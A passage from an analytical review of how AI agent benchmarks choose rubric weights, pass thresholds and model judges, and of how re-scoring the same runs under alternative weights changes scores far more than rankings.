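A frequency rule selects what professionals usually do, which may differ from what makes their work good. A risk section could appear in every report because a regulator requires it. The original insight that makes one analyst worth reading would appear in few reports and fall below the 60% threshold.

The model turns the surviving features into criteria worth 1, 2, 3 or 5 points, from minor detail to defining quality. Catastrophic failures carry negative points. An automated check then compares the positive weights with an expected spread of about 50% at 1 point, 30% at 2 points and 20% at 3 or more. If a rubric with 40 positive criteria matched that spread (the median rubric has 43 criteria), the 20 criteria at 1 point would total 20 points, the 12 at 2 points would total 24, and the remaining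 eight would total between 24 and 40. Those eight, a fifth of the criteria, would therefore hold between 35% and 48% of the positive points.

The expected spread stops a rubric author from calling everything essential. It also assumes that essential requirements make up about the same proportion of every task. That seems unlikely, because a compliance review may depend on one fact, while a market report may have a dozen essential requirements. The team gives no reason for these proportions in its description of the check.

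In OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, experts wrote a separate rubric for each task. *FinProBench* reuses criteria across tasks in the same occupation, so a new task inherits 60 to 70% of its criteria. The FinProBench team estimates that this cuts the work from about four hours to 35 minutes. Basing rubrics on real documents seems to help most in specialized occupations. In the team's own comparison, rubrics that a model wrote from the task prompt alone came within 1.5 percentage points of the document-based ones for 30 conventional occupations, but fell about 21 points behind for 27 specialized ones.

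The team also compared human and AI work using criteria for the occupation as a whole, developed without the human documents being tested. Human work averaged 73.7 out of 100 and the AI systems scored between 69.6 and 70.3, with overlapping confidence intervals. The AI systems may now write nearly as well as the professionals, or criteria based on common features may mostly detect conventions, which language models imitate easily.

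### Fixed shares for broad qualities

Some developers set weights for broad qualities before anyone writes detailed criteria. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 129 tasks from records of real sessions between users and coding agents. They studied the reasons people gave for preferring one piece of work to another, and experts then confirmed 11 aspects of quality, each scored 0, 1 or 2. The experts gave accuracy 50% of the weight, code quality 35% and user experience 15%, based on how much they thought each mattered to users.

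Under these weights, going from the worst user experience score to the best adds 15 points, the same as moving 30% of the way up the accuracy scale. The same weights apply to every task, although the interface presumably matters more to someone who wants a web page than to someone who wants a short data script.

Shi and colleagues offer an experiment as evidence that the rubric captures real quality. They turned the weaknesses found with the rubric into instructions, let the agents revise their work, and scored it again with the same rubric. Scores rose by an average of 10.05 percentage points across 19 combinations of model and agent software. The increase shows that agents can act on the feedback. It is much weaker evidence for the weights of 50, 35 and 15, because scores would also rise if agents followed feedback from a rubric with different priorities and were rescored with it.

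*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests to financial agents, divides each question's 100 points into fixed budgets of 20 for completing the task, 35 for explanation and reasoning, 30 for evidence and accuracy, and 15 for scope and applicability. People set these budgets, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model, drafts the criteria from the question alone and reviews them in a separate call. Explanation and reasoning is worth 35 points whether the model writes three criteria for it or ten, so the budgets work like the upper branches of a PaperBench tree.

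### Process and outcome for agents that use computers

Computer use agents work through a screen, clicking and typing as a person would, and depend heavily on websites their developers do not control. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic judge for these agents and tests it on CUAVerifierBench, a set of recorded runs with human labels. Four of the researchers work at Microsoft Research and one at Browserbase, which sells browser services for agents. The judge uses a language model to write a new rubric for every task, following rules that people developed over three weeks of experiments.

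The judge reports a process score and a separate outcome. The process score is a weighted share between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agent carried out each part of the task given what the websites allowed. The outcome is a yes or no answer to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent finds the right product but can't get past a login page because it has no password, it gets full marks for process but fails on outcome.

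Only the process score allows for obstacles outside the agent's control. Rosset and colleagues do not deduct process points when an item is out of stock, a business has closed, or a website requires proof that the visitor is human. They do deduct points for choosing the wrong product, inventing information, skipping required steps or giving up after one failed attempt. Giving up after one attempt is hard to score. The agent cannot control whether a restaurant is fully booked, but whether it should have tried a second time slot depends on what the user would have wanted.

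Some requirements apply only in certain circumstances. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a shopper who wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic are unavailable. Suppose the rubric gives 2 points for checking the stock, 4 for adding organic berries to the basket, 4 for adding ordinary ones instead, and 2 for choosing the right delivery day. If organic berries have sold out, the judge leaves that criterion out of the score, as OfficeTown does with criteria that do not apply, and an agent that follows the user's instructions correctly scores 8/8. If the criterion were counted, the same agent would score 8/12, or 67%.

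The team also tries to avoid penalizing one mistake several times, as in the earlier example of the agent that books the wrong hotel. Under its rules, criteria should not overlap, and an early error should not lower the scores for later steps. The judge writes the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run, because a model that writes and scores in one step tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. The team deliberately makes an exception for side effects. No rubric can list every unwanted action, so the judge searches the run for them, such as adding an unrequested item to the basket, and penalizes them even though no criterion mentions them.

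To judge the outcome, the team had to decide what a reasonable user would tolerate. It assumes that most people would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, or for booking the right table through a different website unless they had insisted on a particular one, but not for buying a warranty they never asked for. These are sensible guesses, but they act as weights because they determine which faults make the agent fail the whole task. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* counts any procedure the user explicitly required as part of fulfilling the task, so an agent that uses a different booking site fails if the user had required a specific one.

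The researchers measured success by agreement with human labels. Kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7 over 32 experiments, and they attribute roughly half of the gain to better rubric design. An automated research agent that started from nothing reached about 0.55 in a day. According to the team, its judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. This is good evidence for the verdicts on whole runs, but weaker evidence for how the process score divides its points, since many divisions could fit the human labels about equally well.

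### Requirements that nobody stated

Rosset and colleagues found that language models often add requirements the user never expressed, which they call phantom criteria. If the real requirements of a task are worth 8 points and the model adds others worth 4, an agent that does exactly what the user asked scores 67%.

Other developers add unstated requirements on purpose. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, includes criteria for things a user would reasonably expect but not ask for. In its example, a person moving from Florida to Minnesota needs advice on preparing for the cold. The document-based method in *FinProBench* exists largely to find standards that no prompt mentions.

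These positions are compatible in principle, because Rosset and colleagues object to additions the user would not want, and the *EverydayBench* curators try to include only those the user would want. In practice, someone must decide which additions the user would want. One curator who has lived through a northern winter might consider advice about coats and car batteries essential, while another might regard it as padding for someone who asked only for a comparison of removal firms. This decision matters more than most adjustments to weights, because leaving a criterion out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

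The *EverydayBench* curators test their rubric on good and bad pilot outcomes, and revise the criteria until it accepts valid alternatives and penalizes known failures. This catches criteria that reject work the curators already consider good, but it is less likely to catch a preference they all share.

### Settling disagreements

Most teams have a procedure for handling disagreements between people, though the procedures cover different things. The most candid account is in *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents summarize clinical evidence, where the rubrics are labelled as the author's drafts. A script generated them from a common template, with 10 to 12 positive points per item. One type of criterion stays inactive until a physician has confirmed it.

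| Team | Procedure | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, PRBench | A second expert reviews and edits the draft. Later, an independent expert marks each criterion "agree" or "disagree" | Whether each criterion is valid |
| Wang and colleagues, FinProBench | Two people or models score the same document. The team revises or removes criteria with low agreement, and requires a kappa of at least 0.75 | Whether the wording leads to consistent verdicts |
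| Shi and colleagues, Trace2Eval | A third annotator reads two earlier sets of scores and reasons, then decides | The reference score for a piece of work |
| *EverydayBench* | At least three curators reach consensus at every step | The criteria, how to check them and how to grade them |
| *EvidenceAgentBench* | Physicians are to review independently and settle differences in writing before the rubric becomes final | Which criteria stay, and their wording |

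Much of this effort goes into making sure that two judges read a criterion the same way. That is necessary, but judges who agree that a report lacks a risk section can still disagree about whether to deduct 1 point or 5.

In PRBench, expert agreement depended heavily on what the experts were asked. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria when asked only whether each was valid. When two experts judged whether responses met the criteria, on 101 tasks, their average kappa was 0.589, and two of the three model judges did about as well. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only kappa corrects for chance. But approving a colleague's criterion is easy, and an expert may agree with every item on a list that omits the one they consider most important.

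A different drawback of consensus is that it removes the evidence of disagreement. If one curator wanted 2 points for a criterion and another wanted 6, a published weight of 4 looks the same as if both had chosen 4. *EvidenceAgentBench* plans to report how many criteria the physicians kept, edited and deleted, along with the scores after the changes. Adding these figures to a benchmark paper would take little work and would help readers judge how firm the rubric is.

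### Weights as a published policy

The fullest explanation of individual weights comes from outside agent evaluation. *ReproScore* (Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues, 2026) rates collections of research code on how ready they are for another person to run. It gives 30% of the weight to the computing environment, 25% to access to data, 20% to documentation, 15% to whether the code will work on another machine, and 10% to signs that repeated runs will give the same result. It also explains the rank of each weight. For example, the environment comes first because missing or conflicting software is the most common cause of failure, and repeatability comes last because it matters only once the code runs.

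Samuel and colleagues describe these weights as informed defaults and invite others to replace them. The weights are stored in a short text file, with a name and version number, that an archive can copy, change and publish under its own name. Their sample file for bioinformatics raises the weight of data access to 40% and the environment to 35%, and cuts documentation to 10% and portability to 5%.

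Imagine two repositories scored under both files, with no special penalties.

| | Environment | Data access | Documentation | Portability | Repeatability | Default score | Bioinformatics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository X | 90 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 71 | 65.5 |
| Repository Y | 60 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 64 | 70.5 |

X ranks first under the default weights, but Y does under the bioinformatics weights. Each score comes with the name of its weights file, so a reader can see that the rankings differ because the two archives have different priorities, not because of an error. If an archive later revises its weights, it can recalculate old scores from stored records and keep the earlier version for comparison. An agent benchmark could do the same if it published the verdict on every criterion for every run.

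A score can be inaccurate even when its weights are published. When Samuel and colleagues tested 423 repositories, the readiness score barely correlated with whether the code had run successfully, although the environment category helped distinguish one kind of failure from another. They also sharply reduce very low category scores. They found that this had a negligible effect on prediction, but they defend it as a statement of what an archive ought to discourage. Readers can dispute that reasoning because the reduction is disclosed rather than hidden in the code.

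Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, classifies agentic rubrics along four axes, which roughly cover what the judge inspects (evaluation surface), how it checks (verification mechanism), what the points mean (scoring semantics) and where the criteria came from (criterion origin). In these terms, PaperBench uses a model to judge submitted code and its output, combines yes-or-no verdicts through a weighted tree, and takes its criteria from engineers working with one of the replicated paper's authors. AgenticFinBench would differ most in criterion origin, because a model drafts its criteria. Steunebrink also recommends checking a rubric's quality with control submissions and pilot tests against human judges.

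A shared vocabulary would make rubrics easier to compare, but general standards of disclosure are still low. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored eight papers on agent benchmarks and four on older, static tests for disclosure in five fields: the benchmark's identity, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost, and the breakdown of failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 out of 1 and the static-test papers 0.66. Ghaderi scored the papers alone in a single pass, so another auditor might get somewhat different figures. None of the five fields covers rubric weights, so a paper could get full marks without explaining any of its weights.

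### Whether another team would have chosen the same

A careful account of how one team wrote its rubric doesn't show that another team would have written a similar one. Starace and colleagues acknowledge "many different realizations of our paper rubrics which are no less valid" for PaperBench, even though they spent weeks on each rubric and had an original author approve it. That approval means one well-informed person found the weights acceptable, and the same person might have accepted quite different ones.

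Three of the teams described above wrote rubrics for financial work, and each divided the points differently. Scale AI's experts chose a number for every criterion, half the positive criteria in Alibaba's method are expected to be worth 1 point, and AgenticFinBench reserves 35 points in every 100 for explanation and reasoning. But the teams were grading different tasks. A question about tax law, a full valuation report and an agent's answer to a customer may well deserve different priorities, so these differences are only weak evidence that the teams would weight the same piece of work differently.

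To find out how much a rubric depends on who writes it, researchers would have to ask two groups to write rubrics for the same tasks without seeing each other's drafts. PaperBench would suit such a test, because most machine-learning papers have several authors and each rubric involved only one of them. A co-author could write a second rubric from scratch with two different engineers. The wording of individual leaves would surely differ, but that might have little effect on scores. The weights near the top of the tree would be more revealing, because each of them affects every leaf beneath it.

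## The same runs scored under other weights and pass rules

Changing the weights in an existing rubric takes almost no work compared with having a second team write a new one. If an evaluator has stored the verdict on every criterion, a researcher can change the weights or the pass rule and recompute the scores without rerunning an agent or a judge. Any change in the result then comes only from the new weights or pass rule. Because the criteria and verdicts stay fixed, this method cannot show how an agent would have done on criteria missing from the rubric.

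### A benchmark built by bankers

In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks like those junior investment bankers do. The team works at Handshake AI, which recruits experts to make training and evaluation data for AI developers. In one task, the agent must build a spreadsheet showing whether a merger between Raytheon and General Dynamics would raise or lower the buyer's earnings per share, with switches for the tax treatment, the target's debt and the accounting method. Human bankers took five hours per task on average and 21 hours for the longest.

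At least four bankers worked on each task. One wrote the request, did the work and drafted a rubric, a second reviewed everything, and two more had to accept the result. At first, committees struggled to agree, and their rubrics "varied haphazardly between similar tasks". The team then gave the bankers criteria drafted by a language model, templates for common types of task, and targets for how much weight each of six categories should carry. Senior bankers set the targets and gave the most weight to technical correctness. The other categories are client readiness, instruction following, transparency, internal consistency, and risk and compliance.

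The finished rubrics average 150 criteria, each rated "nice to have" (1 point), minor (3), major (5) or critical (10). The four bankers on each task had to agree on these weights, but they were partly agreeing with a template, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent choices would be.

The judge is an AI agent that opens the files and can inspect spreadsheet formulas. On 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks, it matched the bankers' consensus 88.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Two bankers working separately agreed on 84.6%, with a kappa of 0.69. The judge wrongly passed about 19% of the criteria that the bankers considered unmet and wrongly failed about 7% of those they considered met, so the published scores are probably a little too high.

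### Five results for one model

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, had the highest score of the nine. Its performance looks very different depending on how one counts.

| Measure | Result for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Weighted share of points, averaged over tasks | 58% |
| Tasks passed at a threshold of 80% | 16% |
| Tasks passed at that threshold in all three runs | 13% |
| Tasks with every critical criterion met | 2% |
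| Rated outputs that bankers would send as they are | 0% |

Lau and colleagues say the model with the top score failed nearly half of the criteria. It missed 42% of the points, but the share of criteria it missed could be somewhat higher or lower.

A developer comparing two versions of a model would want the weighted share, because it shows small improvements. A bank deciding whether to send an agent's work to clients unread would care much more about the bottom two rows. Bankers reviewed every critical criterion to confirm that failing it would make the work unacceptable to share, so they would consider a run that fails one unusable even if it earns 90% of the points.

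The critical-criteria rule is informative about models' readiness but nearly useless for ranking them. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 each pass it on 1% of tasks, although GPT-5.2 has the higher weighted score on 98% of all tasks. The first-place model leads the models tied for second by only one percentage point.

### Where the 80% threshold came from

To choose a threshold, the team asked 21 bankers to rate work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without reference to the rubrics. In 172 assessments, the bankers judged how close each output was to something they would send to their boss, from 1 (unusable) to 5 (sendable as is). Nothing received a 5. The team therefore counted a 4, "needs light edits", as acceptable too, and looked for the threshold T that best separated acceptable work from the rest. The measure was relative risk:

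relative risk = (share acceptable among outputs scoring at least T) / (share acceptable among outputs scoring below T)

The best threshold was 80%. Bankers were 3.35 times as likely to accept an output above it as one below it (a relative risk of 3.35). A second banker was 3.68 times as likely to accept an output that the first banker had accepted as one that the first had not. Lau and colleagues conclude that the threshold predicts a banker's opinion almost as well as another banker's opinion does.

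But one banker's rating was a poor predictor of another's. When one banker gave one of the better ratings, a second agreed well under half the time. The team also used the same ratings to choose the threshold and to measure its success, which tends to make a threshold look better than it is.

Relative risk also does not determine the absolute chance of acceptance. If bankers accept 10% of the outputs below the threshold, they accept 33.5% of those above it, and about two thirds of the passing outputs are still not good enough. If they accept 25% below it, they accept 84% above it. The ratio therefore does not support Lau and colleagues' interpretation that a pass rate of 4% means about 4% of a model's outputs are nearly good enough to send. The 16% for GPT-5.4 is better understood as the share of its outputs that reach a fairly demanding score.

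### Changing the bankers' weights

To test the weights, the team recalculated the ranking nine times. It compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Nine models make 36 pairs, so reversing one pair gives a tau of (35 − 1)/36, or 0.944.

| Change to the weights | Kendall's tau | Change in the ranking |
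|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 10 become 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.944 | Ranks 3 and 4 swap |
| 1, 3, 5, 10 become 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1 | None |
| 1, 3, 5, 10 become 1, 9, 25, 100 | 1 | None |
| Technical correctness tripled | 1 | None |
| Internal consistency tripled | 1 | None |
| Client readiness tripled | 0.944 | Ranks 3 and 4 swap |
| Instruction following tripled | 0.944 | Ranks 3 and 4 swap |
| Transparency tripled | 0.944 | Ranks 3 and 4 swap |
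| Risk and compliance tripled | 0.944 | Ranks 3 and 4 swap |

GPT-5.4 stayed first and no model moved by more than one place, even though these changes are large. In the steepest version, one critical criterion outweighs 99 nice-to-have criteria. Tripling the weight of a category that holds 20% of the points raises its share to 43%.

The two models that swapped places were Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 53.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6, with 53.2%. Tripling the weight of even the risk and compliance category was enough to reverse them, though it made up less than 1% of the criteria in the judge's validation sample (11 of 1,356). The team also simulated random errors by the judge at the rates it had measured. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 came first and second in all 500 simulations, but Gemini and Opus swapped places in 6.8% of them, so those two are best treated as tied.

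More extreme weights would change the leader. GPT-5.4 led on instruction following, internal consistency and transparency, and roughly tied for first on technical correctness, but Opus 4.6 led on client readiness and on risk and compliance. Opus would have ranked first if all the weight had gone to client readiness, meaning how finished the work looked.

The team found a similar split when bankers compared pairs of outputs without knowing which model had made them. Against Grok 4, which scores far lower, bankers preferred GPT-5.4's work overall in 97.8% of the comparisons that produced a winner. Against Opus 4.6, the figure was 75.9% overall, 82.6% on accuracy and 51.7% on formatting. Lau and colleagues say this is by design, because senior bankers wanted correctness to count most. When the team questioned the raters afterwards, many admitted they had not checked whether the spreadsheets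 contained working formulas or typed-in numbers, which were a systematic fault in Opus's work. A long rubric does catch things that a quick comparison misses, but the preferences cannot serve as an independent test of the weights if the team questions raters because they disagree with the score.

### A gate that mattered more than the weights

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, ran a smaller test of three agents on 70 management-consulting tasks. They work at Deccan AI, another supplier of expert-made data. Half of each report's score is the percentage of yes-or-no checks it passes, about 15 per task. The other half comes from a former consultant, who rates the report from 0 to 3 on each of data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution and format. A 0 on any of the five sets the whole score to zero.

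score = 0.5 × (checks passed, %) + 0.5 × (mean rating / 3) × 100, or 0 if any rating is 0

The researchers tried four other sets of weights. Three moved weight from the checks to the ratings, raising the ratings' share of the score to 60%, 65% and 75%. The fourth gave the checks and each of the five ratings a separate weight, based on how well each predicted whether a report met the benchmark's acceptance standard.

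| Agent | Checks only, no gate | Ratings only, no gate | Equal halves, no gate | Equal halves, with gate | Four other weightings, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 deep research | 60.2 | 63.0 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 to 62.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research | 58.2 | 56.0 | 57.2 | 52.6 | 51.3 to 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.6 | 51.7 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 38.5 to 39.1 |

No agent's average moved by more than 1.3 points, and the agents' order stayed the same. A few sentences in the paper reverse this order, but its tables are consistent. Asthana and colleagues take the result as evidence that their conclusions do not depend on the weights.

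The test of moving weight between the checks and the ratings could have found little, because each agent gets nearly the same score from both, as the first two columns show. Without the gate, no split between the two could change the order, because o3's lower score (60.2) is above Gemini's higher one (58.2), and Gemini's lower score (56.0) is above Claude's higher one (51.7). Changing the weights within the ratings is more likely to affect the order, because Gemini averaged slightly more than o3 on analytical rigour (1.77 against 1.73) and Claude beat Gemini on relevance and format.

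The gate had a much larger effect. It lowered Claude's score by 11.65 points, Gemini's by 4.59 and o3's by only 0.06. Claude received at least one zero on 29 of its 70 reports, often alongside reasonable marks for other qualities, so the gate removed a lot of partial credit. On seven reports o3 got a zero for all five qualities, which left the gate almost no partial credit to remove. Many of Claude's zeros were for data integrity. In a report on delivery riders in India, for instance, it cited a Chinese electronics datasheet. A client might well want such a report to score zero, but the gate accounts for about half of o3's 23-point lead over Claude.

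A stricter pass rule nearly eliminates the lead. To be accepted, a report needs a mean rating of at least 2.5, must pass at least 80% of its checks and can have no zeros. The agents met this standard on 11, 9 and 9 of the 70 tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. If each task instead goes to the agent with the highest score, with ties split equally, Gemini leads with 26.3 tasks to o3's 24.8 and Claude's 18.8.

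Asthana and colleagues also report how strongly each part of the score correlates with acceptance, from 0.55 for execution and 0.52 for the checks down to 0.34 for relevance. They present these correlations as validation of the rubric. But acceptance is calculated from the same ratings and checks, so the correlations show which ratings most often decide the result and cannot show that the rubric agrees with expert judgement. No consultant separately judged whether a client could use the report.

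### One weight that decides whether a tool helps

When the same runs are rescored, the ranking can stay stable while the answer to a more practical question changes. In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild 1,000 diagrams from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides. A model judge scored each slide on text accuracy (20 points), the structure and direction of the relations shown (30), layout (15), editability (25) and visual detail (10). Each agent used two methods, writing code directly and working through a specialized PowerPoint workflow that let it look at intermediate versions of the slide. One of the four models ran in two software systems, which made five agents and ten combinations to rank.

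The team recalculated the ranking under twelve sets of weights, including the original. The weight on editability ranged from 0 to 40 points, and one set weighted all five qualities equally. The rank correlation with the original order never fell below 0.95. The four combinations using GPT-5.5 always ranked in the top four, though the leader changed when editability was worth 40 points.

The effect of the specialized workflow was much more sensitive to how the runs were scored. In every case, the workflow improved text accuracy but reduced editability, mostly because it drew arrows as loose shapes instead of connectors that stay attached when someone moves a box. Whether it helped overall therefore depends on how much weight each of these criteria gets. In the table, Codex and Claude Code are the software systems from OpenAI and Anthropic in which the models ran.

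| Model and software | Effect of the workflow, original weights | Editability weight at which the effect changes sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | +3.2 points | 45.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 in Claude Code | 0.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.5 in Claude Code | −2.2 | 7.2 |
| MiMo-v2.5 in Claude Code | −2.4 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | −3.0 | None |

For MiniMax-M3, the workflow added 2.47 points on the four other qualities, which carry 75 points together, and took away 2.43 of the 25 points for editability. That is a gain of 3.29% on one side and a loss of 9.71% on the other. The formula for two agents changing places also works for two ways of using one agent:

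w* = 3.29 / (9.71 + 3.29) = 25.3%

The original weight of 25 points for editability is almost exactly where the workflow's effect on MiniMax's score changes from positive to negative. With a weight of 15, the workflow raises the score by 1.3 points, and with 35 it lowers the score by 1.3. Both effects are statistically distinguishable from zero. A company that wants to display the slides once would conclude that the workflow is worth using, while one whose staff will revise them would conclude that it isn't. Under the published weights, both would conclude that it makes no difference.

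Human annotators favoured the workflow more often than the rubric scores did. They compared anonymous pairs of slides, with a short summary of how editable each slide was. They ranked the workflow's version higher for four of the five combinations of model and software, including those with Opus 4.6 and MiMo-v2.5, for which the rubric gave the opposite result. Lowering the editability weight brought the rubric's scores closer to these preferences. Fan and colleagues suggest that the annotators rewarded what they could see. That seems plausible, and if so, their preferences don't show how much weight editability should have for someone who has to edit the slides later.

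The ranking is more stable than the workflow result because it depends on larger score gaps. The best and worst combinations are 16 points apart, mostly because some models are better than others. The workflow changes a score by about three points at most, so a modest change in weights can reverse its effect without changing most of the ranking.

### Testing every possible set of weights

Trying a handful of alternatives cannot rule out that some other reasonable choice would have changed the order. A researcher can rule this out completely when a benchmark has only a few broad scores. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build a game from a written design, gives equal weight to three scores, which come from inspecting the code, replaying recorded play, and having a judge play the game adaptively. As with single criteria, two agents can change places only if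 each leads on at least one score, so comparing them on all three covers every possible weighting.

Among nine agents, 30 of the 36 pairs kept their order under every possible weighting. When each score had to carry at least a sixth of the total weight, 34 pairs kept their order and no agent moved by more than one place. Checking every allowed weighting gives stronger evidence that a ranking is stable than a high rank correlation under a few chosen weights, and it also shows which comparisons depend on the choice of weights.

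Which runs are included can matter more than the weights. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents take part in behavioural experiments, weights its three levels of scoring at 15%, 35% and 50%. When every session counted, the order of the models stayed the same under three alternative weightings, even when the third level received all the weight. Counting only the sessions in which the effect was measurable changed ranks two to four. With only those sessions counted, giving the third level all the weight also moved one model from third to second.

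*RubricAtlas* (2026) is an exception to the generally reassuring results. It scores research agents on criteria mined from experts' reports and sorted into a consensus tier and a differentiating tier. Tripling the weight on the differentiating tier produced a ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.96 against the main one. Doubling the weight on the consensus tier gave a tau of 0.73, though Claude still came first. With the consensus tier alone, tau was 0.60 and GLM took the lead. The reported values are consistent with a comparison of ten agents, which form 45 pairs. If there were ten, doubling the consensus weight reversed the order of six pairs, and using the consensus tier alone reversed nine.

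A two-to-one ratio is not unusual. A team that tested only the version favouring the differentiating tier could have reported that the weights had almost no effect on its ranking.

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing

Pass rules have a much larger effect on scores than weights usually do. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm, compromises between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring. It divides each task into checkpoints worth points, and its partial-credit score is:

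score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the run earns every point, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns three of four points scores 37.5%, and one that earns all four scores 100%. The last point therefore adds 62.5 percentage points, while each of the others adds 12.5. This rewards progress, but an unfinished task can never earn more than half marks, so an agent can't reach a high score by nearly finishing everything.

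*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gathers results from 30 agent benchmarks and rescores the three for which it has several verdicts per task. One is a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. It has 1,000 tasks with about 60 criteria each, and a run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Another, τ²-bench, tests agents in customer-service conversations.

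| Benchmark | Verdicts per task | Runs meeting every criterion | Average share of criteria met | Runs meeting at least half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey's legal benchmark | 60 | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| TheAgentCompany | 3 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| τ²-bench | 1.5 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |

On the legal tasks, the same runs look like almost total failure under one rule and moderate success under another. In 8.2% of runs, the agent met at least 80% of the criteria and still failed. If every checkpoint in TheAgentCompany carried equal points, the benchmark's own formula would give an average of about 25%, halfway between the 15.1% and the 34.0%.

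All-or-nothing scores also depend heavily on the length of the rubric. If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each criterion and the criteria are independent, it meets all of them on 66% of tasks with four criteria and 0.2% of tasks with 60. Real criteria are not independent, so the pass rate falls less steeply, but it still falls as the rubric gets longer. Asthana and colleagues quote figures for APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work with about four criteria per task, on which the best model met 53.9% of criteria on average and all of them on 24.0% of tasks. The difference between 24.0% and Harvey's 0.2% does not measure how much harder legal work is, because splitting a requirement in two makes an all-or-nothing test look harder even when the work required is the same.

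The order of the agents barely changed between all-or-nothing scores and average shares. The rank correlation between the two was 0.975 for the five agents on the legal benchmark, 0.986 for the 18 on TheAgentCompany and 1 for the seven on τ²-bench. Among five agents, a correlation of 0.975 results when two tie under one rule and the order otherwise agrees. Krsteski and colleagues warn that these are too few agents to support a general conclusion. The all-or-nothing ranking on the legal benchmark is especially fragile because it depends on fewer than ten successful runs, assuming each agent attempted each task once.

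### A rule that did change the ranking

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found much larger changes in ranking. They studied SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which agents try to make existing programs run faster. It has no rubric, but combining its task scores raises the same problem as combining criteria. For each task, the benchmark divides the agent's speed-up by an expert's, so a score of 1 means the agent matched the expert. It then takes the harmonic mean of these scores, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score.

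A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to that sum. A task with the lowest score the benchmark allows, 0.001, adds 1,000, about twice as much as matching the expert on all 498 tasks. In effect, the benchmark gives the most weight to each agent's worst failures. For the eight agents in the study, the ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task made up a third of the sum.

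The researchers then raised the lowest score to 0.5, so that a single task could add no more than 2. Six of the eight agents changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs reversed. Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, GPT-5 fell from second to fifth, and Opus 4.6 rose from third to first. Chen and colleagues do not recommend 0.5, and they accept that someone who fears disastrous slowdowns could reasonably want heavy penalties. But Opus 4.5 was not better on most tasks, though a reader who sees it in first place would probably assume so. It beat the expert on 212 tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so on 258.

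### Why rankings look steadier than scores

Across these studies, changing the scoring usually changed agents' scores far more than their ranking. GPT-5.4's banking result ranges from 58% to 2% depending on the scoring, while nine different weightings moved no model by more than one place. A stricter pass rule lowers every agent's score, but the order tends to hold because agents that meet more criteria on average also tend to meet all of them more often. A mostly stable ranking helps someone choose between two agents, but deciding whether an agent is good enough to use at all depends on the score itself.

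Some of the apparent stability also comes from how the studies choose and compare agents. The consulting study ranked only three agents, which can appear in just six orders, so random shuffling would reproduce the original ranking one time in six. Its unchanged ranking is therefore much weaker evidence of stability than an unchanged ranking of nine or ten agents would be.

Large gaps between scores have a similar effect. In the banking benchmark, scores run from 29% to 58%, and 33 of the 36 pairs are at least two points apart. A new set of weights would be very unlikely to put Grok 4, with 31%, above GPT-5.4, but easy comparisons like this still count towards Kendall's tau. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 swap places, tau is 0.944 across all nine models. If the study had included only the top five, which make ten pairs, the same swap would have given a tau of 0.80. Adding weak or outdated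 models to a benchmark therefore makes its ranking look more robust without making the close comparisons, which buyers mostly care about, any more reliable.

Weights matter less when criteria are correlated, as expected from the old argument for equal weights. In the consulting study, correlations among the five ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, and the average rating correlated at 0.80 with the share of checks passed. By contrast, the PowerPoint workflow improves one quality at the expense of another, and a single weight determined the conclusion for MiniMax-M3.

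The results also depend on which alternative weights are tried, and in most of these studies the benchmark's own developers chose them. None of the consulting team's three simple variations gave the automatic checks more weight than the ratings, and the tests of the bankers' benchmark changed one category at a time. A developer could make the test more demanding by reporting, for each close pair of agents, the smallest change in weights that would reverse their order. Readers could then judge whether a reasonable person might have made that change.

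## Tests of methods for setting weights

Re-scoring shows how much a result depends on the weights, but not which weights are better. To compare weights, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on them, usually a set of preference labels. Each question in the dataset has two answers and a label showing which is better, and a weighting method succeeds on a pair if it gives the better answer the higher score. Random guessing succeeds half the time. Researchers also use the scores as rewards in training and measure how good the trained model becomes.

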